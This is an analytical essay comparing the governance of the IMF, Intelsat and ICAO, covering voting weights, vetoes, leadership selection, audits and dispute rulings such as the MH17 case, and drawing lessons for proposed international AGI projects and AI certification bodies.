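The directors usually decide by consensus, but they know how many votes each has, so an objection from the United States presumably matters much more than one from a constituency with 2 per cent of the votes.

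### The 85 per cent veto

Most IMF decisions, including loans, need only a majority of the votes cast. But the Articles of Agreement, the IMF's founding treaty, require 85 per cent of all votes for major decisions such as changing quotas, amending the treaty or expelling a member.

The United States has about 16.5 per cent of the votes, which leaves 83.5 per cent for the other 190 members. If a proposal needs 85 per cent, the United States can therefore block it by abstaining, even if every other member supports it. The United States cannot block a loan by itself, so the Bretton Woods Project slightly overstates this power when it describes it as a veto over any major decision.

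Any group with more than 15 per cent of the votes has the same power. Japan, China and Germany together have about 17.5 per cent, and the members of the European Union have about 25 per cent. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa together have about 14 per cent, which is just too little for a block.

The United States delayed one IMF reform for five years without voting against it. In 2010 the IMF's governors agreed to double the quotas and move some voting power to emerging economies. The reform depended on an amendment that needed acceptance by three-fifths of the members, with 85 per cent of the votes. Congress approved it only in December 2015. By 21 January 2016, 149 members with 94.04 per cent of the votes had accepted, according to the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendment of the Articles of Agreement* (2017). Without the United States, they would have had about 77 per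 cent, too little for the amendment to pass.

The United States has also kept its veto despite a large fall in its share of the votes. In 1945 it had about a third of the votes, and an amendment needed 80 per cent. By the 1970s its share was close to 20 per cent, and the members raised the threshold to 85 per cent.

The United States can also in effect block changes to the quota formula, as T20 Brasil's *Reimagining the IMF* points out. China has about 6 per cent of the votes but produces roughly a sixth of world output at market exchange rates. In *Governance Reforms of the Bretton Woods Institutions*, Nordquist and Christoph (2024) expect no significant change in vote shares before 2028 and report that the United States and Japan are reluctant to give China a much larger role.

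The United States has a smaller share of IMF votes than of the world economy, where its share is about a quarter at market rates. The stronger complaint is therefore about its veto, which lets it block other countries' votes from rising in line with their economies.

### Why the head is always European

The Executive Board selects the Managing Director, the IMF's head, for a five-year term by a majority of the votes cast. No rule mentions nationality, but every Managing Director since 1946 has been European and every president of the World Bank has been American. This practice began as an informal bargain between the United States and Western Europe.

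They still have nearly enough votes to enforce it. The European Union and Britain together have about 30 per cent, the United States brings the total to 46, and Japan brings it to 52. These totals are approximate because some European countries share a director with non-Europeans. Even so, a rival would need almost everyone else's support, and few governments will spend effort on a candidate who is likely to lose.

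In 2011 the Board promised an open selection on merit. Christine Lagarde, then France's finance minister, defeated Agustín Carstens, the head of Mexico's central bank. In 2016, 2019 and 2024 the Board received only one nomination, each time for a European. In 2019 the governors abolished the age limit of 65 so that Kristalina Georgieva of Bulgaria, who was 66, could take the job. By contrast, WHO's 2027 election, in which members have equal votes, has attracted seven candidates.

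The Articles of Agreement have a rule on dismissal, unlike the founding treaties of the IAEA and the OPCW. The Managing Director must leave "when the Executive Board so decides", and the Board need not give a reason. In 2021 a law firm working for the World Bank reported that the Managing Director, Kristalina Georgieva, had pressed staff in her previous job there to improve China's place in a business ranking. She denied it. The Board was not required to give her a hearing, but it questioned her and the firm's lawyers before declaring its full confidence in her.

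### From surveillance to expulsion

In a process called surveillance, IMF economists review each member's policies, usually every year, and report to the Executive Board. The Board has little power to enforce the resulting advice. According to *Global Oversight*, a chapter of the IMF's official history, in the 1990s countries with no need to borrow "could freely ignore the Fund's counsel, and often did". Rich countries are the least likely to borrow, so surveillance is weakest for the countries whose policy mistakes would do the most damage to others.

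Members also have firm obligations, including a duty under Article VIII to supply accurate economic data. The main penalty for a breach used to be a ban on borrowing, which was often too severe for the offence. A 2003 IMF staff paper proposed milder steps, and the Board adopted them in 2004.

| Step | Votes needed | Can the United States block it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding of a breach, with remedies and a deadline | Majority of votes cast | No |
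| Statement of concern, then declaration of censure | Majority of votes cast | No |
| Loss of access to IMF loans | Majority of votes cast | No |
| Suspension of voting rights | 70% of all votes | No, it would need allies with another 13.5% |
| Expulsion | Majority of governors, with 85% of all votes | Yes |

Unlike the IAEA's board, the Executive Board can find a breach without having to take the case further. It can take every step except expulsion, which requires a decision by the Board of Governors. The IMF has expelled only one member, Czechoslovakia, in 1954, after it withheld economic data.

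### Argentina's inflation figures

In 2007 Argentina's government took control of the consumer price index at the national statistics institute. By 2012 the official inflation rate was about 10 per cent, while private economists estimated around 25 per cent. The low figure helped the government politically and saved it money, because its payments on some bonds rose with official inflation.

The Executive Board found Argentina in breach in July 2011 for supplying inaccurate data on prices and economic output. It gave the government time to correct the data, then issued a statement of concern in September 2012. On 1 February 2013 it censured Argentina and set a new deadline of 29 September, according to the IMF (2013). MercoPress' *IMF censures Argentina remedial measures expected by September* (2013) reported that Argentina was the first country to be censured over its data.

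Argentina's economy minister, Hernán Lorenzino, complained that the IMF punished countries that did not follow its prescriptions. He also announced a new national price index, according to MercoPress' *Stories for February 2nd 2013* (2013). The old one covered only greater Buenos Aires. The government thus rejected the criticism but made some concessions, though it missed the September deadline.

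The next steps would have been a ban on borrowing, then suspension of voting rights, and finally expulsion. The Board took none of them. In December 2013 it noted that Argentina had still not adopted the measures, and set further deadlines. The new index appeared in February 2014, but private estimates of inflation remained well above it.

A ban on borrowing was a weak threat to Argentina, which had paid off its IMF debt in 2006 and did not want another loan. Argentina had also stopped cooperating with IMF surveillance, and by January 2013 its regular review was 62 months late (IMF, 2013).

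The dispute ended after a change of government. Mauricio Macri became president in December 2015 and rebuilt the statistics institute with technical help from IMF staff. The Board accepted the output figures in August 2016 and the price index in November. It lifted the censure on 9 November (IMF, 2016), more than five years after finding the breach. In 2018 Argentina took the largest loan in the IMF's history.

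The censure probably helped a little. It kept the false figures in the news and gave the new government a list of corrections that would restore its credibility. But Macri also wanted foreign investors to return, which would have given him good reason to fix the statistics even without a censure.

The case against Argentina was also easy to prove. Anyone could compare official inflation with shop prices, and private economists did so every month. An AI agency judging whether a government had hidden a training run would have much less public evidence. Argentina had under 1 per cent of the votes, and the IMF has never censured a leading shareholder. The United States could not block a censure alone, but it would need far fewer allies to do so than Argentina did.

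### Intelsat under American control

The United States could have built a global satellite system by itself, since it was well ahead in the technology and had the only Western rockets that could launch the satellites. But the Kennedy administration wanted a success in the space race and influence in developing countries, and it did not want the telephone company AT&T to build a private monopoly serving mainly rich countries. In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private company with fifteen directors, three of them appointed by the president, and told it to work with other countries.

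Negotiations took only two years. The United States kept them out of the UN, where it expected developing countries to demand equal votes, and talked mainly with the Europeans, Canada, Japan and Australia. In August 1964 they signed interim agreements that created Intelsat. Comsat managed the system and also cast the American votes, so it held a majority on the committee that oversaw it.

Votes in Intelsat depended on each country's expected use of the satellites, which negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. The negotiators also counted long-distance domestic calls, which gave the United States credit for calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. A treaty that weighted votes by use of AI or by computing power would lead to similar arguments about what to count.

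The American share of the votes started at about 61 per cent. New members could take up to 17 per cent in total, with every founder giving up the same proportion of its votes, so the American share could not fall below 61 × 0.83, or 50.6 per cent. Forethought gives the initial share as 60.1 per cent, which implies a minimum of 49.9. This is probably a slip for 61.0, since Forethought also puts the minimum at 50.5.

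The United States had a permanent majority of the votes in Intelsat, so it could take ordinary decisions alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed the support of other members with at least 12.5 per cent of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia together held only 8.5 per cent, so the United States needed some European votes. For some of these decisions, including those on budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent if the members had not agreed after 60 days. The Europeans could therefore delay a launch for two months, but the United States could then go ahead with the support of Canada, Japan and Australia.

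Intelsat took most decisions unanimously in practice. It launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969.

### The permanent treaty of 1971

The Europeans had accepted these terms partly because the interim agreements committed everyone to negotiate permanent ones. Both sides expected the American lead in technology to shrink, which would strengthen the Europeans' position. Talks began in 1969 and nearly deadlocked before Japan and Australia proposed a compromise. The resulting treaty, the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), took effect in February 1973.

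| Organ | Members | Votes | Main powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly of Parties | All member states | One each; two-thirds of those voting | Gives views on general policy, confirms the head, approves amendments, expels states |
| Meeting of Signatories | All investors, which were governments or the telecommunications bodies they chose | One each; two-thirds of those voting | Sets general rules on charges and access |
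| Board of Governors | About 20 large investors or groups, plus up to five regional groups | Weighted by use, with a maximum of 40% | Runs the system, approves budgets and contracts, appoints the head |

Intelsat's member states had equal votes on matters that concerned them as governments, while the largest users controlled the money. Smaller investors could pool their shares to qualify for a seat on the Board. A group of at least five from the same region could also ask for a seat, however little they had invested. Use of the system was therefore not the only route to a Board seat, just as technical capability is not the only route to one at the IAEA.

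The Board tried to decide unanimously. If it could not, a proposal could pass with the approval of at least four governors who together held two-thirds of the weighted votes, or of all but three governors, however many votes those three had.

Suppose Intelsat's Board had 25 governors and the United States held the maximum 40 per cent of the votes. The other governors would hold 60 per cent, which is less than two-thirds. At the IMF, this would give the United States a veto. At Intelsat, 22 governors could pass a proposal the United States opposed, so it would need three other governors to help block one. To pass its own proposal under the weighted rule, it would need at least three other governors who together held at least 26.7 per cent of the votes.

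If a member's use entitled it to more than 40 per cent of the votes, the Board divided the excess equally among the other governors. A member with 52 per cent on a board of 25 would have lost 12 percentage points, and each of the other 24 governors would have gained half a point.

The members recalculated the shares every year from actual use. If other countries made more calls by satellite, the American share fell automatically, and Congress did not have to approve the change. Treaty amendments were also harder for the United States to block. Once the Assembly had approved an amendment, it took effect if two-thirds of the states, holding two-thirds of the investment, ratified it, or if 85 per cent of the states did, regardless of their investment. At the IMF, an amendment needs the support of both a set proportion of the members and a set proportion of the votes.

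Intelsat took six years to replace Comsat as its manager. The Board first appointed a Secretary General, Santiago Astrain of Chile, who handled administration but had no authority over Comsat. Comsat continued to run the satellites under a contract while the Board studied permanent arrangements with help from at least three consulting firms. Astrain took over as Director General at the end of 1976 and supervised Comsat until its contract ended in 1979. The gradual handover gave Intelsat time to build its own management without interrupting the service.

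The Board appointed the Director General, and the Assembly confirmed the choice. The Board alone could dismiss the Director General, but only "for cause". This gave the Director General more protection than the head of the IMF has, though the treaty did not define cause or require a hearing. José Bustani would have had a stronger case against the OPCW under such a clause.

Intelsat reviewed compliance differently for investors and states. The Board could suspend an investor that failed to correct a breach within three months, and the Meeting of Signatories could then expel it. Only the Assembly could judge a state, and its only penalty was to declare that the state had withdrawn. The largest investor had no extra votes in the Assembly, so a two-thirds majority of those voting could have expelled the United States. The threat was hardly credible, though, because expulsion would have removed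 the organisation's biggest customer.

Intelsat also could not stop its members from building rival systems. A member planning one had to consult the organisation first, but the Board and the Assembly could only make recommendations. Members did not have to consult it about systems built solely for national security.

### Forethought's plan for an "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's 2025 paper argues that an international AGI project must appeal to the United States because the leading developers are American. Like Intelsat, the project could give the United States most of the control but require some allied support for important decisions. A small group of allies could sign interim terms quickly and leave the difficult questions for later. Forethought does not claim such a project would be better than leaving development to regulated companies.

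The paper suggests that AGI might be harder to share than satellites because its military uses are more important, which would make the United States more reluctant to share it, and because governments have been much less involved in building it. But the United States depends on the Dutch company ASML and Taiwan's TSMC for advanced chips. Allies therefore have more to bargain with than the Europeans had in 1964, which might get them better terms but also slow the talks.

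Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which its author calls a work in progress, proposes a project founded by the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The founders would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and members would agree not to train the most powerful models outside the project without its permission.

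| Shareholders | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Countries that follow the project's rules | 10% |
| For sale to other countries, companies and individuals | 23% |

The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, so it could settle most questions alone by simple majority. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). The United States could block any of these decisions, because everyone else together would fall short of two-thirds of the votes.

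The allies' influence would depend partly on whether shares owned by companies, which could not vote, count toward the total when votes are tallied. The plan leaves this open. If companies bought the entire 23 per cent and the project counted only the remaining shares, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, and would meet the two-thirds requirement alone. The need for six founders would then be the only check on it. The plan's draft treaty text omits that condition and requires only two-thirds of the votes.

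If the project counted all the shares instead, the United States and the other founders together would have 67 per cent, just above two-thirds. Without support from other shareholders, the United States would need nearly every founder to agree. So the same division of shares could leave the allies with almost no power or give even a small ally a veto, depending on which shares count.

Enforcing the treaty would also be a major decision, which means the United States could block any action against itself. Forethought therefore proposes safeguards besides voting. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all the founding members would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If technically possible, the project would also encrypt the models and divide them among the founders, and six founders would have to agree before anyone could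 unlock a model.

These safeguards may matter more than the voting rules, since a government that had decided to take over the project would ignore a lost vote. They would have to work against the country that hosted half of the data centres and probably the companies building the models. A reader commenting on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* raised the opposite worry, that a project shared among several countries could hardly keep the technology from spreading. Dividing the models would also help limit the spread, but the staff would still know how to build them.

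### Winning over the leading state or entrenching it

The history of Intelsat supports Forethought's claim that weighted votes can make an organisation acceptable to the leading state. The United States avoided the UN partly to escape equal voting. It probably would not have accepted having one vote among many while supplying most of the technology.

Washington had committed itself to an international system before it consulted its allies or had a serious plan for the organisation, so the weighted votes did not win over a reluctant government. An American government that wanted to develop AGI alone might prefer to keep all of its own project rather than hold 52 per cent of a joint one.

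A large vote did not keep the United States committed to Intelsat either. In 1984 President Reagan allowed American companies to compete with Intelsat, and in 2001 its members privatised it. The United States has stayed in the IMF, where it has a veto, and left WHO, where it had one vote, but the two organisations differ in too many other ways for this to prove much about the effect of voting power.

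The main argument against Forethought's plan is that it would make American dominance permanent. Forethought largely concedes this in its 2026 paper, which describes the plan as a way for the United States to "entrench its dominance in AI" through a monopoly that it mostly controls. Forethought responds that the likely alternative is an American monopoly with no foreign votes at all. That is a good reason for the other founders to join if they have no better option. It is much less persuasive to countries outside the project, which would have to give up building their own advanced AI in return for cheap access and a share of the profits.

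| | IMF | Intelsat, 1964 | Intelsat, 1973 | Forethought's 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American votes | About 16.5% | About 61%, never below half | No more than 40% | 52% |
| Could the United States decide alone? | No | Yes, on ordinary matters | No | Yes, on ordinary matters |
| Could it block alone? | Yes, where 85% is required | Yes | No, it needed three other governors | Yes |
| How its share could change | With American consent | As new members joined | Every year, with use | With American consent |

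Intelsat's members avoided locking in their initial terms by agreeing from the start to renegotiate them, when the Europeans expected to catch up. Forethought's draft treaty copies this promise, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. By then the United States might be much further ahead, since AGI could speed up research. Forethought acknowledges that a country whose lead is growing has less reason to trade long-term influence for control at the start.

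The allies would be safer if they settled the later terms before AGI existed, while the United States still needed their chips and researchers. For example, the founding treaty could reduce the American share to 40 per cent on a fixed date and adopt Intelsat's rule that a proposal passes if all but three governors support it. The United States might refuse to join on those terms. But if it would not give up its majority while it still needed allies, they would have little reason to expect it to do so later.

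## The International Civil Aviation Organization: a council that sets standards, audits and judges

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency in Montreal, writes the common rules for civil aviation. Its 193 member states license pilots, aircraft and airlines, and ICAO audits how well they do it. Its board, the Council, adopts the rules, appoints ICAO's head and judges disputes between members. In May 2025 the Council ruled on the merits of such a dispute for the first time, holding Russia responsible for shooting down Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014.

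In *International governance of civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed a similar arrangement for AI. An international organisation would certify that a country oversees its AI developers properly, and the country's own government would deal with the companies.

### Three classes of seats

The Assembly, which meets at least every three years, elects the Council. The Chicago Convention of 1944, ICAO's founding treaty, requires adequate representation for three classes of states, and the Assembly votes on each class separately. ICAO announced the states elected in the first two classes on 27 September 2025, and the Assembly filled the third class on 30 September.

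| Class | States elected in September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Chief importance in air transport | Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, United Kingdom, United States |
| Largest contribution to facilities for international air navigation | Argentina, Colombia, Denmark, Egypt, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Switzerland |
| Representation of all major regions | Fourteen others, including Malaysia, Morocco, Poland, Qatar and Uruguay |

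The first two classes resemble the IAEA's designated seats, but ICAO's full membership elects the countries that fill them. The Convention has no formula for "chief importance", so a country with a huge aviation industry can still lose the vote for a seat.

Members vote by secret ballot, and a candidate needs votes from a majority of the states voting. ICAO's election rules count any state that submits a ballot as voting, so leaving a candidate's name unmarked has the same effect as voting against it. A candidate can therefore lose even when there are enough seats for every candidate.

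The Council had 36 members until 12 June 2026, when an amendment signed in 2016 raised the number to 40. The amendment needed 128 ratifications, and Ecuador supplied the last one, according to CAPA's *ICAO Council to expand from 36 to 40 member states* (2026). It took less than ten years to enter into force, whereas the IAEA's 1999 amendment is still not in force. The number of ratifications ICAO required stayed at 128, and its members didn't have to agree on a list assigning every state to a region.

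A special session of the Assembly filled the four new seats on 20 November 2026. Ethiopia and Türkiye received 133 votes each, Oman 125 and Indonesia 110, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia Wins Seat On Expanded UN Aviation Council With 133 Votes*. Kazakhstan came fifth with 78 votes from the 158 states voting, according to Lifenews' *Итоги выборов в Совет ИКАО*. That was two votes short of the required majority.

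### Russia's two defeats

Russia lost its council seat among the states of chief importance in 2022, after its invasion of Ukraine. Ten of the eleven candidates in that class were elected with at least 147 votes each, while Russia received 80 and needed 86, according to FlightGlobal. It fell short again in 2025, when it received 87 votes and needed 93, according to The Herald's *Russia fails to win back UN aviation council seat in rebuke* (2025).

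Russia fell six votes short both times. The thresholds imply that about 170 states voted in 2022 and about 185 in 2025, so about 47 per cent of voting states supported Russia in both years. The MH17 ruling came four months before the 2025 election and had no visible effect on Russia's support.

That is a lot of support for a government whose invasion 141 states had condemned at the UN in March 2022. Some governments probably thought that a major aviation country belonged on the Council regardless of its conduct, and the secret ballot let them vote that way without having to defend it. An open ballot might have produced a much heavier defeat.

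Russia asked for another ballot in 2022. The Assembly's president called the circumstances "unprecedented", and the French representative replied that countries don't vote again because they dislike a result (Aviación al Día, 2022). Russia's request had some basis in the rules, which provide for further ballots when too few candidates win a majority to fill the places. But the Assembly sets only a maximum number of seats for each class, so it could also leave a seat unfilled and elect an extra state in another class. The Assembly did not accept Russia's call for a repeat vote, according to GDN Online's *Moscow fails to win back UN aviation council seat in rebuke*.

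The 2025 election seems to have ended that way. The Council had recommended 11, 12 and 13 seats for the three classes, according to ICAO, but the Assembly elected 10, 12 and 14 states. Russia did not stand for any of the four new seats in 2026, according to Ukraine's foreign minister in UNN's *Russia did not even dare to run for the ICAO Council*.

### The Secretary General

The Council appoints ICAO's head, the Secretary General, without a vote in the Assembly, so the full membership has less influence over the appointment than at the IAEA, the OPCW or WHO. A government that dislikes the head can only try to change the Council at the next election. Juan Carlos Salazar of Colombia has been Secretary General since August 2021 and is serving a second three-year term.

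The Chicago Convention also lets the Council decide how to end the Secretary General's appointment, subject to any rules the Assembly makes, which is more than the founding treaties of the IAEA and the OPCW provide. But the Convention doesn't require stated grounds or a hearing, so a Secretary General could be as exposed to dismissal as Bustani was unless the Council or the Assembly had adopted those protections.

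### How the Council adopts a standard

ICAO's standards cover matters such as runway markings, pilots' qualifications and the investigation of accidents. They appear in annexes to the Chicago Convention, which the Council can change without asking each government to ratify a new treaty. The process, which typically takes about two years, has five main steps:

1. Technical experts draft the standard, and the Air Navigation Commission, ICAO's highest technical body, reviews it. The Commission is growing from 19 members to 21.
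2. Governments comment on the draft.
3. The Council adopts it with the votes of two-thirds of its members, now 27 of 40.
4. Members have at least three months to object. The standard takes effect unless a majority of them, now 97 states, register disapproval.
5. A state that cannot or will not comply notifies ICAO of the difference between its own practice and the standard, and the Council tells the other members.

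A government that does nothing is treated as accepting the standard. Fourteen Council members can block a standard at the third step by voting no or abstaining, but a government without a seat would need 96 others to object with it. Six European Union member states sit on the Council, according to an EU decision preparing for a vote on accident investigations (European Union, 2026). Even if all six opposed a standard, they would need eight other members to join them to block it.

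The right to file differences makes it easier for states to accept majority voting, since a government that loses the vote can keep its own rule. But under the Chicago Convention, states must recognise each other's aircraft certificates and pilots' licences only if the issuing country's requirements meet ICAO's minimum standards. A country with weaker rules therefore risks having other governments turn its aircraft away. Over the high seas, ICAO's rules of the air apply without exceptions because no single state controls that airspace.

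An AI agency could use the same method to update its technical rules without years of ratification, although two years would still be slow for AI. It should be more careful about copying the right to opt out. Aviation can tolerate many small differences because pilots can look them up before a flight. But a state that hosted several leading AI developers could file a difference against the most important safety rule and remain a member in good standing.

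### Auditing the regulator

A country can write a standard into its law without enforcing it. ICAO began compulsory audits of its members' safety oversight in 1999, after a voluntary programme. The auditors examine whether a government has the laws, trained staff, procedures and powers it needs to supervise its own industry. They do not inspect every airline.

The auditors work through several hundred questions, such as whether a country's regulator has enough qualified inspectors and whether it follows up on the faults those inspectors find. The country's score is the percentage of applicable questions with a satisfactory answer.

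Because each audit question counts equally, a country with good laws and records can score well even when one serious failure puts passengers in danger. ICAO therefore has a separate warning, the "significant safety concern", for cases where a regulator creates an immediate risk by letting somebody operate without meeting the minimum requirements. ICAO gives the government a chance to respond and warns the other members. If the government doesn't fix the problem quickly, ICAO publishes the concern.

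Thailand's audit shows how other countries can respond to such a warning. ICAO's auditors visited in January 2015 and found that the Thai regulator had certified airlines without properly checking that they met the requirements. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights before ICAO made its concern public that June. Thai AirAsia X and NokScoot had to abandon planned services, but existing flights continued. In December the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), after its own assessment against ICAO standards, barred Thai airlines from starting services to the United States.

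Thailand replaced its regulator and began recertifying its airlines. ICAO lifted its warning in October 2017, but the FAA did not restore Thailand's top rating until April 2025. ICAO could not ground Thai aircraft in 2015 or make other governments readmit them in 2017.

The penalties put pressure on Thailand because it wanted more flights and tourists, but they would have much less effect on a country already cut off for other reasons. In June 2022 ICAO published a significant safety concern about Russia, which had put foreign-owned leased aircraft on its own register. By then Western governments had closed their airspace to Russian airlines, so they had little more to withhold.

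### The MH17 case

Flight MH17 was on its way from Amsterdam to Kuala Lumpur on 17 July 2014 when a Russian-made Buk missile hit it over Donetsk, where pro-Russian separatists were fighting Ukrainian forces. All 298 people on board died. Many of them were Dutch, and 38 lived in Australia.

Australia and the Netherlands brought a case under Article 84 of the Chicago Convention, which allows any state involved in a disagreement about the treaty to ask the Council to decide it. They relied on Article 3 bis, which requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. Members added that article after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983.

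| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2022 | Australia and the Netherlands bring the case |
| March 2023 | The Council decides that it has jurisdiction |
| 2024 | Russia stops taking part |
| 12 May 2025 | The Council finds that Russia broke Article 3 bis |
| 30 June 2025 | Date of the decision that Russia is appealing |
| 18 September 2025 | Russia appeals to the International Court of Justice |
| 29 June 2026 | Russia files its written arguments |

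Kommersant's *МИД России: Москва будет добиваться отмены решения по рейсу MH17* reports that Russia left the proceedings because ICAO would not conduct its own investigation and because Russia considered most of the Council biased. According to ICAO, the Council continued without Russia and found the claims "well founded in fact and in law". The UK Government's *MH17* describes the result as "a clear majority" of Council states but gives no count. The decision needed 19 votes, a majority of the Council's 36 members at the time.

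The Netherlands and Australia then asked the Council to help with talks on reparations and to order Russia to take part, according to The Kyiv Independent's *International Civil Aviation Organization rules Russia responsible for downing MH17*. Russia's foreign ministry later complained that the Council had demanded such talks, so the request apparently succeeded at least in part.

Russia wants the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, to declare the decision void. It mainly argues that the Chicago Convention doesn't apply during armed conflict, as ASIL explains. Article 89 of the Convention preserves the "freedom of action" of states affected by war. But in 2014 Russia denied that it was a party to the fighting in eastern Ukraine, which makes it harder for Russia to claim that freedom now. In case the Court rejects this argument, Russia also objects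 to the standard of proof, the Council's handling of evidence, its reasons for holding Russia responsible and the extent of its powers.

Australia and the Netherlands now have to reply in writing before the Court holds hearings, according to RIA Novosti's *Россия будет добиваться отмены решения совета ИКАО по MH17* (2026). Meanwhile the decision has no legal effect, because Article 86 suspends most Council decisions during an appeal. Prime's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026) reports that Russia's foreign ministry also says the decision is frozen.

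If the Court upholds the decision and Russia still refuses to comply, the Assembly would have to suspend Russia's voting power under Article 88 of the Chicago Convention, which applies to any state found in default. Like Syria's suspension from the OPCW, this would probably do little to change the government's behaviour.

### Whether delegates can act as judges

Russia's foreign ministry argues that Council members "aren't independent justices or arbitrators but merely representatives" of governments, according to TASS's *ICAO chooses to simply rubber-stamp MH17 crash investigation*. The description is accurate. Delegates take instructions from their capitals, and many have no legal training. Their governments also have other business with the states in the dispute, a connection that would require a judge to step aside.

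The only formal protection is that a party to a dispute may not vote on it. This is stricter than the IAEA's rule, but it doesn't cover governments that have an interest in a dispute but aren't parties to it. Malaysia, for example, could vote on MH17 whenever it had a Council seat, although its national airline lost the aircraft and its officials helped to investigate the crash.

Russia's complaint doesn't by itself make the decision invalid. The Chicago Convention openly gives disputes to a council of states, and Russia accepted the Convention. The ICJ hasn't objected to the arrangement either. In 2020 it dismissed appeals by Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in a dispute with Qatar over closed airspace. The four states had complained that the Council confirmed its jurisdiction by secret ballot, without deliberating or giving reasons. The Court found no fundamental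 unfairness, partly because jurisdiction was an objective question of law that it could answer for itself.

Deciding who fired a missile is much harder to do that way, because it means weighing witnesses, intercepted calls and fragments of metal. Independent judges have so far agreed with the Council. In November 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men of murder over MH17 and acquitted a fourth for lack of evidence. In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights also held Russia responsible. Russia rejects both the Council's decision and the European Court's. The judges' agreement makes it less likely that the Council reached the wrong result, but it is little evidence that delegates could have established the facts themselves, because they had years of Dutch-led investigation to rely on.

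The Council's record before 2025 also suggests that diplomats are more comfortable mediating than ruling. India's 1952 complaint against Pakistan and the United States' 2000 complaint against fifteen European countries over aircraft noise both ended without a ruling on the merits. In cases like these, a council of states may do better than a court because its members can offer each other something in return for a settlement, though they have much less to bargain over when an airliner has been destroyed.

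A second case of this kind has reached the ICJ. In January 2024, Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom brought proceedings against Iran before the ICAO Council over the Ukrainian airliner that Iranian forces had shot down near Tehran four years earlier. Iran appealed a preliminary Council decision to the ICJ in April 2025, before the Council had ruled on the merits (ICJ, 2025).

A political body is easier to accept as the first to decide if its decisions can be appealed to independent judges. But an appeal suspends the decision, which gives the losing state years of delay. A new treaty could let the finding stand during an appeal and suspend only the remedy. It could also have judges establish the facts in cases involving deaths or deliberate concealment. The council would mediate before the judges start and choose the response after they finish.

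### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose applying ICAO's division of labour to AI. States would found an International AI Organization, which would set minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI and certify the countries that met them. National regulators would license and supervise AI companies. The proposal excludes military uses of AI, just as the Chicago Convention excludes military aircraft.

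Trade restrictions would give countries a reason to seek certification. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop exports of specialised chips and other inputs to those countries. A country might have to apply both restrictions to obtain its own certificate, so each new member would give the remaining countries a stronger reason to join.

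The idea of auditing a government's oversight comes from ICAO, but the harsher treatment of countries that fail comes mostly from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 governments founded in 1989 to fight money laundering. The FATF has about 40 members, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards, many of them partly to avoid the consequences of falling short.

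Officials from other governments carry out the FATF's reviews. They read a country's laws, visit for about two weeks and give separate ratings for the rules on paper and for the results in practice. A country that does badly usually has about a year to improve. The FATF may then put it on the "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring or, in the worst cases, on the "black list". It asks governments to apply extra checks or stronger countermeasures to countries on the black list. In October 2022 it added Myanmar to the black list, which already included Iran and North Korea.

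Banks often respond to a listing before governments require them to, because customers from a listed country cost more to check. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) estimated that grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP.

| | ICAO | FATF | Proposed AI organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it assesses | A government's oversight of aviation | A government's controls on illicit finance | A government's oversight of civilian AI |
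| Who assesses | Auditors working for ICAO | Officials from other governments | The organisation |
| Public result | Scores, and serious unresolved concerns | Reports, a grey list and a black list | Certified or not |
| Who applies the penalty | Each government, as it chooses | Governments and banks, after a joint listing | Governments, through import and export bans |

ICAO and the FATF differ in who decides on a bad result. ICAO's staff can confirm a serious safety concern without a Council vote, so a government cannot protect an ally by abstaining. The FATF's members decide on listings by consensus, which lets a few of them keep a country off the lists. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 but put it on neither list over the next two years, despite repeated requests from Ukraine. A certificate that controlled access to most of the world's market would attract heavier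 lobbying than an ICAO finding or a FATF listing, so an AI organisation would be safer leaving the assessment to its staff.

### Where certification would struggle

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), which Trager co-wrote shortly before the certification proposal, describes a similar body. The paper notes that ICAO, the FATF and the International Maritime Organization monitor whether countries adopt good rules and sometimes whether they enforce them. It also reports that some observers want more intrusive oversight, including inspecting large data centres the way the IAEA inspects nuclear sites.

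These observers have a point, because a country that lost its certificate would still have its computers, and its government could develop a dangerous model for its own use without exporting anything. A developer could also publish a model free of charge, and it would reach other countries without going through customs. Trade restrictions would work best on countries that want to sell AI or buy chips, just as aviation restrictions worked best on Thailand.

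The import ban would also be hard to apply. Every aircraft displays its registration, but a car or a medicine carries no sign that an uncertified AI system helped to design it. Customs officials would have to trust the manufacturer's paperwork or trace every supplier. The first bans would probably cover AI services and chips, where governments can at least identify the seller.

The largest problem is enforcing the standard against leading countries. In 2016 FATF assessors rated the United States non-compliant on the transparency of company ownership, but it has never appeared on FATF's grey list. An AI organisation that refused to certify the United States or China would be asking its other members to give up the products of most leading developers, which would give those members a strong reason to lower the standard instead. The threat of losing certification would be more believable if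 the organisation could withdraw it for one type of AI at a time, because members would then have an option between a complete ban and doing nothing.

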